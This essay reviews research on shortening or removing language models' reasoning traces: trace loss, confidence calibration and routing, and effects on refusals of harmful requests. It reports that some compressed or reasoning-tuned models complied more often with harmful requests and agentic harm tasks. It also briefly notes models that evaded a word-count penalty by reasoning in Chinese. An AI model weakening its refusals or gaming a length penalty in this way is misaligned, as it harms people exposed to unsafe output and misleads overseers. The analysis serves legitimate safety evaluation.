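Developers can remove a model's reasoning trace without meaning to. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. They then measured how often each model still wrote a complete trace that a program could separate from its answer. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, that rate fell to zero on chemistry questions, as the models had learned to write short worked solutions instead. Their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of the trace.

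The loss of traces reduced accuracy more on maths, which wasn't in the fine-tuning data. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K questions, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It got 98% right when it wrote a trace, which implies about 53% when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because the model dropped its trace more often on harder questions. Even so, the results fit Kim and colleagues' account, in which a model can do without expressing doubt on familiar, repetitive questions but not on others.

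This decline is partly avoidable. Some training formats represent the missing reasoning trace as an empty block, and the model learns to leave the block empty. Twist and colleagues excluded that block from the training loss, so training no longer rewarded the model for skipping its reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept nearly all of their traces on maths and code, and many more on chemistry than they had without the change. The change also lowered Qwen3-8B's chemistry score, which peaked at 44 to 47%. It worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which often started a trace but didn't complete it.

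When the trace disappears, readers also lose a way to inspect the model's work. In the grid problem, the full response shows the model working out that the top row adds up to 8 and then failing to use that result, while the bare answer "1000" doesn't show what went wrong. However, a trace isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Twist and colleagues' measure shows only that a trace is present and complete, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers came with invalid traces more often on unfamiliar problems, where readers would most want to rely on the traces.

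## Whether the model's confidence stays accurate

A direct-answer model shows little or none of its working, so its stated confidence may be the only warning that an answer is unreliable. The warning is useful only if confidence drops on questions the model can't answer. Distillation could prevent that drop, because it trains the student to match the teacher's confidence from the question alone, while the teacher's high confidence is justified by a solution it was given.

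### How certainty passes to the student

Zhang and colleagues study this problem in on-policy self-distillation. Their models write brief reasoning and an answer, then a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The training loss covers every token, including that number, and the teacher, which is shown a correct solution, assigns higher probability to numbers close to 1.

Three propositions support the argument. Let $X$ be the question and $Z$ the privileged context. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of a right answer is $\mu(X)=P(R=1\mid X)$ given the question alone and $\mu_T(X,Z)=P(R=1\mid X,Z)$ given both the question and the context.

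If the context says anything useful about $R$, no function $g$ of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The smallest possible average squared error is

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_T(X,Z)-g(X))^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\right]>0.$$

Suppose a model solves the pencil problem 40% of the time. Half of the hints raise its success rate to 70%, and the other half, which are misleading, lower it to 10%. A student that can't read the hint does best by guessing 0.4. That guess is always 0.3 away from the teacher's figure, so the average squared error is 0.09.

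Developers don't normally train on misleading hints, though. If they keep only the helpful ones, the teacher's success rate is 70% and the student's target is 30 points too high. For any set of contexts that help on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{helpful}}\left[\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X)\right]>0.$$

Zhang and colleagues write that the student's best guess at the teacher's figure is the student's own success rate, which is true with the balanced hints. With only helpful hints, the best guess is 0.7, so even a student that predicted its teacher perfectly would be overconfident.

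The other proposition is about entropy, $H$, the spread of a model's probabilities. If the student multiplies 17 by 24 in one of two ways, each half of the time, the entropy of that choice is 1 bit. A teacher that has read a solution using one of the two ways might give it a probability of 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. In general, for reasoning text $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(A\mid X,Z)\right]<H(A\mid X).$$

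Zhang and colleagues conclude that training makes the student's probabilities artificially sharp, but their proof shows only that the targets are sharper. If the solutions are split evenly between two ways of multiplying, the student that minimizes reverse KL still splits its probability evenly between them. Sharpening is more likely when the training set has one fixed solution per question. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found a large drop in entropy in a DeepSeek model but almost none in Qwen3-8B with thinking off, the setting that Zhang and colleagues used.

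The student could also have learned to state 1.0 in a simpler way. In one of the two training methods, the demonstration in the teacher's prompt ended with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher may just have copied that number. Training with demonstrations that have no confidence line would help separate the two explanations.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on requests that require the right call to a software tool. The teacher receives a demonstration from the dataset in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and one of the student's own correct attempts in SDPO. The table gives mean confidence on familiar questions and, in brackets, the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

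| Model and task | Untouched | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897 (58.7) | 0.972 (48.1) | 0.935 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (32.4) | 0.996 (32.0) | 0.973 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.831 (49.3) | 0.882 (43.0) | 0.949 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (36.7) | 0.981 (30.5) | 0.985 (30.5) |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank every time. They nevertheless write that training systematically worsened overconfidence and widened the gap. Under SDFT, for example, Qwen3-8B's confidence on chemistry rose by 7.5 points while its accuracy rose by 18.1 points, from 31.0% to 49.1%. Calibration error and the Brier score also improved in all eight comparisons.

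These results contradict the claim that distillation worsens calibration, at least on familiar questions. They still support a narrower claim, that training raised the model's confidence when it should have lowered it. The original model was already far too confident, and if its confidence had stayed at 0.897, the gap under SDFT would have been 40.6 points instead of 48.1.

Confidence also became less informative in two of eight comparisons. On tool use, the chance that a right answer from Qwen3-8B got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085 under SDFT, because nearly every answer had a confidence of about 1. For Olmo-3-7B on chemistry, it fell from 0.488 to 0.397. It rose in the other six comparisons.

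Zhang and colleagues also describe a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", in which larger and more capable models remain overconfident. Their tests of commercial models don't support anything as strong as a law. On the same chemistry questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean confidence of 99.7% and got 71.9% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean confidence of 83.8% and got 83.8% right. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident on average.

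### Training the student on its own success rate

Their remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), replaces the teacher's certainty with a measurement of what the student can do:

1. The student attempts the question eight times without any privileged context.
2. A checker marks the attempts. If five are right, the target confidence is 5/8, or 0.625.
3. The student makes another attempt, and the training program replaces the confidence it stated with 0.625.
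4. The program also writes 0.625 over the confidence in the teacher's prompt.
5. Distillation then proceeds as usual. The student learns its reasoning from the teacher, but learns to state 0.625 as its confidence.

The attempts come from the current version of the model, so the target rises as the model improves. With only one attempt per question, the target would always be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues found that four or fewer attempts still left the model overconfident.

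The fourth step relies on the teacher repeating the number in its prompt. Its success makes it more plausible that copying caused much of the overconfidence.

On tool use, adding CaOPD to SDPO cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.298 to 0.133 and raised its accuracy from 66.2% to 70.9%. On chemistry, calibration error fell only from 0.157 to 0.141, and accuracy barely changed at about 80%. A reinforcement learning method that rewards calibration directly had a similar error on chemistry, 0.143, but its accuracy was only 65.8%.

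The results with SDFT are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues highlight an overconfidence gap of −0.7 points on tool use, but the calibration error was 0.228, so errors in opposite directions must have cancelled out. On chemistry, the Brier score improved from 0.477 to 0.281, but the model got half of these questions right, so stating a confidence of 0.5 every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

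In one example where the remedy works, a user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24. Both the SDFT model and the CaOPD model call the right tool but add parameters the user didn't ask for, which counts as an error. The SDFT model's stated confidence is 1.00, while the CaOPD model's is 0.10, low enough that an application could stop the call and ask a person to check it.

How much computation CaOPD adds depends on the training method. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so CaOPD adds only the checking. SDFT normally generates one, so adding eight more means generating about nine times as much text. Zhang and colleagues call this overhead modest, but the timing they cite comes from SDPO. Once trained, the model needs no extra attempts, whereas estimating confidence by sampling eight answers would take eight times as much computation for every question.

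CaOPD also needs a way to check answers during training. When Zhang and colleagues used agreement with the teacher's answer in place of a checker, the calibration error of Qwen3-8B with SDFT rose only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

### On an unfamiliar subject

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models trained on tool use with chemistry questions, and the models trained on chemistry with tool-use tasks. Each table cell lists accuracy, mean confidence and calibration error, in that order.

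| Model and unfamiliar test | Untouched | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 30.9%, 0.897, 0.587 | 36.7%, 0.961, 0.599 | 44.3%, 0.334, 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7%, 0.971, 0.324 | 66.2%, 0.991, 0.329 | 64.7%, 0.954, 0.307 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 33.8%, 0.831, 0.492 | 32.9%, 0.903, 0.574 | 38.1%, 0.752, 0.371 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4%, 0.911, 0.367 | 50.0%, 0.872, 0.381 | 54.4%, 0.864, 0.320 |

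Here SDFT raised the calibration error in all four tests. Most of the accuracy gain from training didn't carry over to the new subject, while the rise in confidence did in three of the four cases. This pattern is worrying in a distilled model, but the evidence for it is thin. Only Olmo-3-7B's calibration error on chemistry rose much. The tool-use scores move in steps of about 1.5 points, which suggests the test had only 68 questions, so the small increases there could easily be noise.

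Training on tool use barely changed Qwen3-8B's calibration error on chemistry, which was 0.587 before and 0.599 after. Zhang and colleagues call the result a complete collapse of calibration, but they compare the 0.599 with the 0.486 of a model trained on chemistry.

CaOPD had the lowest calibration error in every row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a general skill of expressing its internal uncertainty as a number, but that conclusion seems too strong. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence was still 0.954, although about 65% of its answers were right. On chemistry, it was underconfident by 11 points on average, yet its calibration error was 0.358, so its confidence in many individual answers must have been far off. Its Brier score there was 0.365, worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by stating 0.443 for every answer. It also separated right answers from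 wrong ones no better than the SDFT model.

Reinforcement learning, like self-distillation, can leave a model more overconfident on new material. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct maths answers. The model's calibration error hardly changed on maths, but it rose from 0.419 to 0.609 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even though accuracy there improved slightly.

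### Whether more reasoning makes confidence more accurate

A student model's poor calibration results from skipping the reasoning trace only if the model would have been better calibrated after writing one. Studies of reasoning length have conflicting results on whether writing a trace improves calibration, partly because they measure different things.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that long reasoning reduces overconfidence on problems with several solutions. In one task, a model has to find every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target. For example, three subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} add up to 5: {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. A model that lists two of them with 95% confidence counts as overconfident, because it has found only 67% of the solutions.

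With short reasoning, all three model families had a calibration error above 78% on the other task, building timetables. Long reasoning lowered this error substantially. Models that reasoned longer stated lower confidence, and their confidence fell as problems got harder, whereas confidence stayed high with short reasoning. Searching for more solutions probably gives a model evidence that its list is incomplete.

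Two of the three comparisons are between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the difference isn't due to reasoning length alone. The third compares Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Even with thinking on, it found only 10% of the valid timetables and had a calibration error of 77%. Thinking reduced the model's overconfidence, but most of it remained.

Deeper reasoning improved calibration on average across the tests in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), although the paper concludes, seemingly to the contrary, that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy on GPQA by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy rose a little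 and calibration error rose much more.

The overconfidence is clearest on questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, where calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. A full comparison would also include the questions the models got right, where higher confidence improves calibration.

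The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. More reasoning helps calibration when it leads the model to the answer or to evidence that its answer is incomplete, but it hurts calibration when the model lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply, because the model then generates more arguments for a guess.

The other evidence that reasoning raises overconfidence is weaker. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from the reports of the UN's climate science panel and asked it to predict how confident the panel's experts were in each one. Larger thinking budgets made its ratings too high. The model was rating other people's confidence, so this is weak evidence about whether a model's confidence in its own answers is accurate.

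*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four reasoning budgets. It reports that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, but also that calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the budget grew from light to heavy. These results can't both be true of the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If the calibration errors are correct, calibration improved as the budget grew from light to heavy, which is the opposite of what the title suggests.

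Written reasoning can also help calibration because a second reader can examine it. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the original reasoning trace and asked it to look for flaws and state a new confidence level. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model gave only its answer, the second copy would have no reasoning to examine.

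### Using confidence to decide when to reason

If a model could tell in advance which questions it can answer directly, it could save its written reasoning for the rest. Suppose 100 questions fall into three groups:

- 50 easy ones, with 48 right when the model answers directly and 49 right with full reasoning;
- 30 medium ones, with 21 right directly and 27 with reasoning;
- 20 hard ones, with 4 right directly and 14 with reasoning.

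Suppose also that the model accurately estimates its chance of a correct direct answer as 0.96, 0.70 and 0.20 for the three groups. A router, a program that chooses between the two modes, selects the direct mode whenever the estimate reaches a threshold.

| Threshold for a direct answer | Answered directly | Right in total |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 0 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 83 |
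| Never reason | 100 | 73 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the model skips reasoning on 50 of the 100 questions and gets one fewer right. If it skipped reasoning on 50 questions chosen at random, it would get 8.5 fewer right on average.

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, produces an estimate of roughly the kind a router needs. The model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. During training, it makes 32 attempts at each maths problem. If $c_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $\bar c$ is the share of the 32 that are right, the reward for a correctly formatted attempt is

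$$R_i = c_i + 1 + \left[1-(p_{\text{pre},i}-\bar c)^2\right]+\left[1-(p_{\text{post},i}-c_i)^2\right].$$

The 1 after $c_i$ is a reward for following the format. If 24 of the 32 attempts are right, the best confidence to state before answering is 0.75 in every attempt. After answering, the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right, which may be higher or lower than 0.75.

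Finlay and colleagues trained a 7B and a 30B model this way and compared them with versions that state only one confidence. On familiar maths, the 7B model's calibration error was 0.028, about half that of the best alternative. On GPQA and TriviaQA, CALIBER had the lowest calibration error at both sizes. On SimpleQA, where the models got only about 5% right, the errors were still 0.296 and 0.399.

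All of those scores use the confidence stated after reasoning, which comes too late to save any tokens. Finlay and colleagues didn't test routing, but they do report the average confidence stated beforehand:

| Test | 7B, answers that turned out right | 7B, wrong | 30B, right | 30B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maths | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.936 | 0.912 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.514 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
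| GPQA | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.890 | 0.888 |
| SimpleQA | 0.429 | 0.372 | 0.878 | 0.876 |

The 30B model's confidence estimate is close to 0.9 on every test. On SimpleQA it was about 0.88, but the model got only 5% of the questions right. A router that used this estimate would send almost every question the same way. The 7B model's estimate is more useful because it falls on the harder tests and is somewhat higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. On GPQA, however, the difference between correct and wrong answers nearly disappears.

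One possible reason is the training schedule. Finlay and colleagues found that the early estimates tend to collapse to a few values, so they first trained only those estimates, for 400 steps on the 7B model but only 100 on the 30B model. They stopped once the estimates covered a wide range, but judging by these averages, the 30B model's estimates carry little information.

Two examples from the 7B model show both kinds of routing mistake. When asked whose secretary Della Street was, the model gave a confidence of 0.20 beforehand and then correctly answered Perry Mason, so a router would have triggered reasoning on a question the model might well have answered directly. When asked who was convicted of murdering Lana Clarkson, it gave a confidence of 0.80 and then the wrong name. Its confidence fell to 0.20 after reasoning, but a router would already have chosen a direct answer.

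These two mistakes have different effects. An estimate that is too low wastes tokens but doesn't lower accuracy as long as reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues' smallest CaOPD model, with 0.6 billion parameters, makes this mistake. Its mean confidence is about 0.3, but about 58% of its answers are right. They suggest using such models to decide which questions to pass to a larger one, but they haven't tested this.

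If a model's confidence estimate stays too high on harder problems, a router that uses it will skip reasoning where reasoning matters most. Kalwar and colleagues' fine-tuned graph-colouring student model, answering without reasoning, got 88.7% of familiar graphs right but only 11.4% of harder ones. If it still estimated its chance of being right at 0.887 on the harder graphs, a router with a threshold of 0.8 would answer all of them directly and score 34 points below the original model with thinking on.

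If the confidence estimates are too high but still in the right order, developers can raise the threshold, provided they have some graded answers from the new subject. If the order is lost as well, no threshold does better than choosing at random.

Another problem with using CALIBER's early estimate for routing is that it predicts the model's chance of success with reasoning, not how much reasoning would improve on a direct answer. A question the model has almost no chance of answering in either mode gets a low estimate, but reasoning about it is a waste. Developers could train two estimates, one for each mode, and use reasoning only when the difference justifies the extra computation.

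### Confidence in a bare answer

None of these experiments tested the confidence of a student trained to answer without reasoning, on familiar or unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues studied short worked solutions, Finlay and colleagues studied models that wrote full traces, and the studies of reasoning length compared longer reasoning with shorter. It is therefore unknown whether such a student's confidence falls along with its accuracy outside the training data.

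The closest evidence comes from Finlay and colleagues, whose models stated their confidence before reasoning, and so also without written steps. That confidence matched accuracy poorly on unfamiliar questions. Models that skip their reasoning may do better when they state confidence after answering, because they then have more information than a model that has only read the question, including how much more probability they gave that answer than others.

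Researchers could directly test the confidence of a model that gives only answers. They could have Kalwar and colleagues' graph-colouring student model output a confidence level after each list of colours, on both familiar and harder graphs.

CaOPD would also take little compute to apply to such a model, because eight lists of colours come to about 540 tokens, less than a tenth of one full trace on the same kind of graph. But training only on familiar graphs would mostly teach the model to state high confidence, because it gets most of them right. The training set would need graphs that the model often gets wrong, so that it can learn to recognise difficult ones.

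## Refusals, unanswerable questions and other languages

Developers who shorten a model's reasoning usually train and test it on maths. But the parameters that determine when the model stops reasoning about a maths problem also affect whether it refuses harmful requests, recognises that a text doesn't contain an answer, or handles questions in other languages. When all the training questions are maths problems, the loss stays the same if the model becomes more willing to help with a crime, so the training does nothing to preserve its refusals.

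Side effects of this kind also appear when training adds reasoning. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), fine-tuning on maths reasoning made a 7-billion-parameter model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 95% of the harmful requests in StrongReject, a standard test set, but OpenThinker-7B, which was fine-tuned from it, refused only 37%. OpenThinker-7B also scored 34% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, down from 68% for the original model. The refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 96% to 89%. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, also found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started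 from.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways that shortening a trace could weaken refusals. Training may overwrite the parameters that produce them, or the trace may become too short for the model to detect that a request is harmful. If the first explanation is right, refusals could decline even when the trace stays long. If the second is right, removing the trace should weaken refusals without any training.

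### Comparing methods of shortening the trace

Zeng and colleagues tested a range of methods:

- L1, by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, uses reinforcement learning to make the trace fit a length stated in the prompt. The Exact version aims for that length, and the Max version treats it as an upper limit.
- Thinkless uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose whether to reason.
- TokenSkip removes the less important tokens from traces. Zeng and colleagues call it training-free, but Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink It*, list it among methods that fine-tune a model on the trimmed traces.
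- VeriThinker trains the model to verify solutions.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the other.

They also tested the instruction "Be concise.", models made by merging other models' parameters, and a model fine-tuned with O1-Pruner. Nearly all of these produce shortened reasoning traces, and none tested answers given without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues describe L1 as distillation, but it learned to control length through reinforcement learning, so its results are only indirect evidence about student models that copy a teacher.

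The tests compared each model with its own uncompressed baseline, using the same prompts, settings and judge. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that another model, Llama Guard 3, classifies as safe. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and tools, and a lower completion rate is better. The other two tests were the multilingual MMLU-ProX and the unanswerable questions from FaithEval. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

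| Version | HarmBench, safe | AgentHarm, completed | MMLU-ProX, correct | FaithEval, recognised as unanswerable | Tokens on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% | 76.2% | 505 |
| "Be concise." | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
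| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1-Exact gave unsafe responses to 40 more of the 400 HarmBench requests than the original model. That increase is about three times the standard error of the difference, even if the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, and L1-Max had a similar increase. The increase on AgentHarm is less certain because it is only about 11 tasks out of 176, and the 176 tasks are variants of only 44 harmful behaviours.

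The number of tokens doesn't explain these losses. TokenSkip shortened the HarmBench traces more than L1-Exact did, but lost only 3.5 points. The instruction "Be concise." made the traces longer, and the score still fell by almost 6 points. Part of that drop may be noise, but overwriting can't explain it because the instruction doesn't change the model's parameters.

Llama Guard's mistakes probably didn't cause the drop under L1. In an audit of 513 judgments, it agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time and made mistakes in both directions at similar rates. Errors like these tend to make real differences look smaller. If the error rates were the same for both models, a measured drop of 10 points would correspond to a true drop of about 12. The audit doesn't rule out that Llama Guard is more lenient toward one model's style of answer.

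Zeng and colleagues generated one response per request, always choosing the most likely token. A model that would refuse a request 55% of the time may therefore score the same as one that would always refuse it. Sampling several responses would show how often a harmful request succeeds when repeated. HarmBench also contains no harmless requests, so a model could improve its score by refusing everything.

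### Questions without an answer

L1 had a very different effect on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained for maths. The share of unanswerable questions it recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6% with L1-Exact and to 36.6% with L1-Max. Its HarmBench score fell only from 21.5% to 20.3% with L1-Exact, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

The token counts for this model are consistent with the idea that it needed more tokens to reason. L1-Exact cut its traces on the unanswerable questions from 1,125 tokens to 395, but barely changed their length on HarmBench. A small model may need to write out its search through a passage before it can tell that the answer is missing. Qwen3-8B improved on the same questions even though L1-Exact cut its traces by 29%, so a larger model may do more of that search without writing it out.

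Thinkless started from another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 53.2% to 36.4%, the HarmBench score from 18.3% to 15.3%, and multilingual accuracy from 20.6% to 19.8%. Shorter average reasoning can't explain these losses, because Thinkless wrote more than its baseline on all three tests, including an average of 691 tokens instead of 487 on the unanswerable questions. The averages don't show how often Thinkless skipped its reasoning trace, which would be the most relevant figure for direct-answer models.

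*Why2Speak* (2026) studies the related decision of whether a model should intervene or hold back. Without its reasoning, the base model intervened almost every time. Part of this effect came from disrupting the format the model was used to, since replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than removing it. The content of the reasoning also had some influence, because keeping the first half moved decisions back towards those made with the full reasoning. A model trained to answer directly would be used to the new format but would still lack the content of the reasoning.

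### Other languages

On MMLU-ProX, the two L1 versions of Qwen3-8B gained 1 to 2 points, while TokenSkip lost almost 6. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, L1-Exact gained 4 points and VeriThinker lost 10. These changes may not be about language, because the benchmark consists of difficult exam questions and training that improves reasoning could raise the score in every language, including English. Comparing the change in English with the change in each of the other languages would separate effects on reasoning from effects on language.

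The merged models show another trade-off between languages and refusals. Their baseline, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 40.7% on the multilingual test MMLU-ProX. Three of the merges raised this to about 66% but lowered the score on HarmBench, which tests refusals, from 71.5% to between 62.0% and 64.5%. The ordinary Qwen3-8B also scores about 66% on MMLU-ProX, so these merges may have restored an ability that the baseline had lost.

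Training models to write less can also change the language they reason in. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter probably missed much of the text.

### A score that lets saved tokens offset lost refusals

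Zeng and colleagues' normalized efficiency score rates each compressed model relative to its own baseline. If the compressed model scores $A$ on a benchmark with an average of $L$ tokens, and its baseline scores $A_0$ with $L_0$ tokens, then

$$E=\left(\frac{A}{A_0}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{L_0}{L}\right)^{0.5}.$$

They interpret a score above 1 as a net benefit and a score below 1 as a net loss. The exponents give accuracy more weight than length, but a large enough reduction in tokens can make up for lost accuracy.

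Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of harmful requests using 1,000 tokens, and a compressed version responds safely to 72% using 640. Then $E = 0.9^2 \times \sqrt{1000/640} = 0.81 \times 1.25$, or about 1.01. By this score, the compressed version is slightly better, although unsafe responses have risen from 20% to 28%. With an exponent of 3 on accuracy, $E$ would be 0.91, a loss. Under the standard exponents, halving the tokens offsets a 16% relative fall in accuracy.

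After training with O1-Pruner, QwQ-32B-Preview's HarmBench score fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, about as much as Qwen3-8B's fell under L1, while its average length fell from 1,718 tokens to 847. Its efficiency score was 1.02. Based on this and two other scores above 1, Zeng and colleagues suggest that pruning a model of this size may offer a favourable balance. That reading is generous, because the model gave 28% more unsafe responses after pruning.

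The result also depends on whether the formula uses the rates of safe or unsafe responses. With the unsafe rates, 35.8% before and 45.8% after, the same calculation would give 0.87. Zeng and colleagues varied the exponents for the Qwen3-8B models and found that the score stayed on the same side of 1 in 129 of 135 cases. That check didn't include the pruned 32B model, whose score falls below 1 if the accuracy exponent is 3 or the length exponent is 0.3. For refusals, it seems better to set a minimum acceptable rate first and compare token savings only among the models that meet it.

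### Whether shorter reasoning has to do harm

Zeng and colleagues trained their own models with DPO to find out whether the losses are avoidable. They used response pairs from two public general-preference datasets, keeping only those in which the better response was also shorter. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the resulting Qwen3-8B model matched its baseline's accuracy with 19.3% shorter traces. It lost 3.8 points on HarmBench and less than one point on each of the other tests in the table above.

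This comparison makes DPO look somewhat better than it should. On HarmBench, DPO shortened traces by only 5%, compared with 19% for L1-Exact. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, its traces became 4 to 7% longer, and it solved one fewer problem from each year. DPO therefore compresses traces only mildly, and mostly on easier questions.

The same training gives better evidence on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, where the average trace length on HarmBench fell from 1,378 tokens to 376 and the share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Shortening traces by almost three-quarters therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals. Recognition of unanswerable questions also rose, from 68.4% to 75.2%, although the traces on those questions got longer. Zeng and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit came from DPO or from the data. Training L1 on the same general conversations, or using DPO on maths problems,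 would help answer that.

Another approach is to train for safety and length together. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Balaji, Chen and colleagues found that L1 models trained only on science and maths often gave unsafe responses. They trained these models further on safety examples, rewarding safe responses and penalising those that missed the requested length. The models became safer, but were still less safe when they had fewer tokens for reasoning. The test had only 60 requests, and Llama Guard judged safety in both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned what Llama Guard accepts.

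Developers could also train models for safety before the usual fine-tuning. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with a mixture of safety and general reasoning data. For the Qwen3-4B base model, this lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 34.1% to 6.6%. The models largely kept this improvement after further fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples, whereas models without the earlier stage lost more of their safety. The later fine-tuning didn't aim to remove reasoning, so it is uncertain whether the improvement would survive training that does.

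### Refusing without written reasoning

If refusals depended on the reasoning trace, turning it off should make a model comply more often. Zhao, Sui and colleagues tested this by closing the thinking block before the model could write in it. The table shows refusals on StrongReject and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions.

| Model | Refusals, with trace | Refusals, without | MMLU-Pro, with trace | MMLU-Pro, without |
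|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% | 79.8% | 39.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% | 88.5% | 58.1% | 44.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4% | 64.8% | 43.8% | 48.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.2% | 99.2% | 71.6% | 41.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.0% | 98.3% | 72.9% | 48.2% |

Every model refused more harmful requests without its reasoning trace, so reasoning training hadn't erased their ability to refuse. But Zhao, Sui and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the models may have become less willing or able to help in general. The large drops in their MMLU-Pro scores make this plausible.

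Zhao, Sui and colleagues also replaced each trace with a summary written by GPT-4o. This raised s1.1-32B's MMLU-Pro score from 43.8% to 69.6% and its instruction-following score from 37.3% to 54.2%, while refusals rose only to 54.0%. They conclude that overlong reasoning hurts general performance. But GPT-4o may also have corrected mistakes while summarising, so a model that shortened its own traces might gain less.

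In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested models on both harmful and harmless requests. For 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and request type, turning thinking on did not change whether the model usually refused or complied. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. None of them got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

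A simple classifier could also predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, with up to 88% balanced accuracy. This doesn't prove that the decision had already been made, because the classifier might recognise the kinds of request that the model refuses after reasoning. Ri and colleagues found more direct evidence by cutting traces short, which showed that different continuations usually led to the same decision after the first 20% of a trace. When a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, 71 to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the final response.

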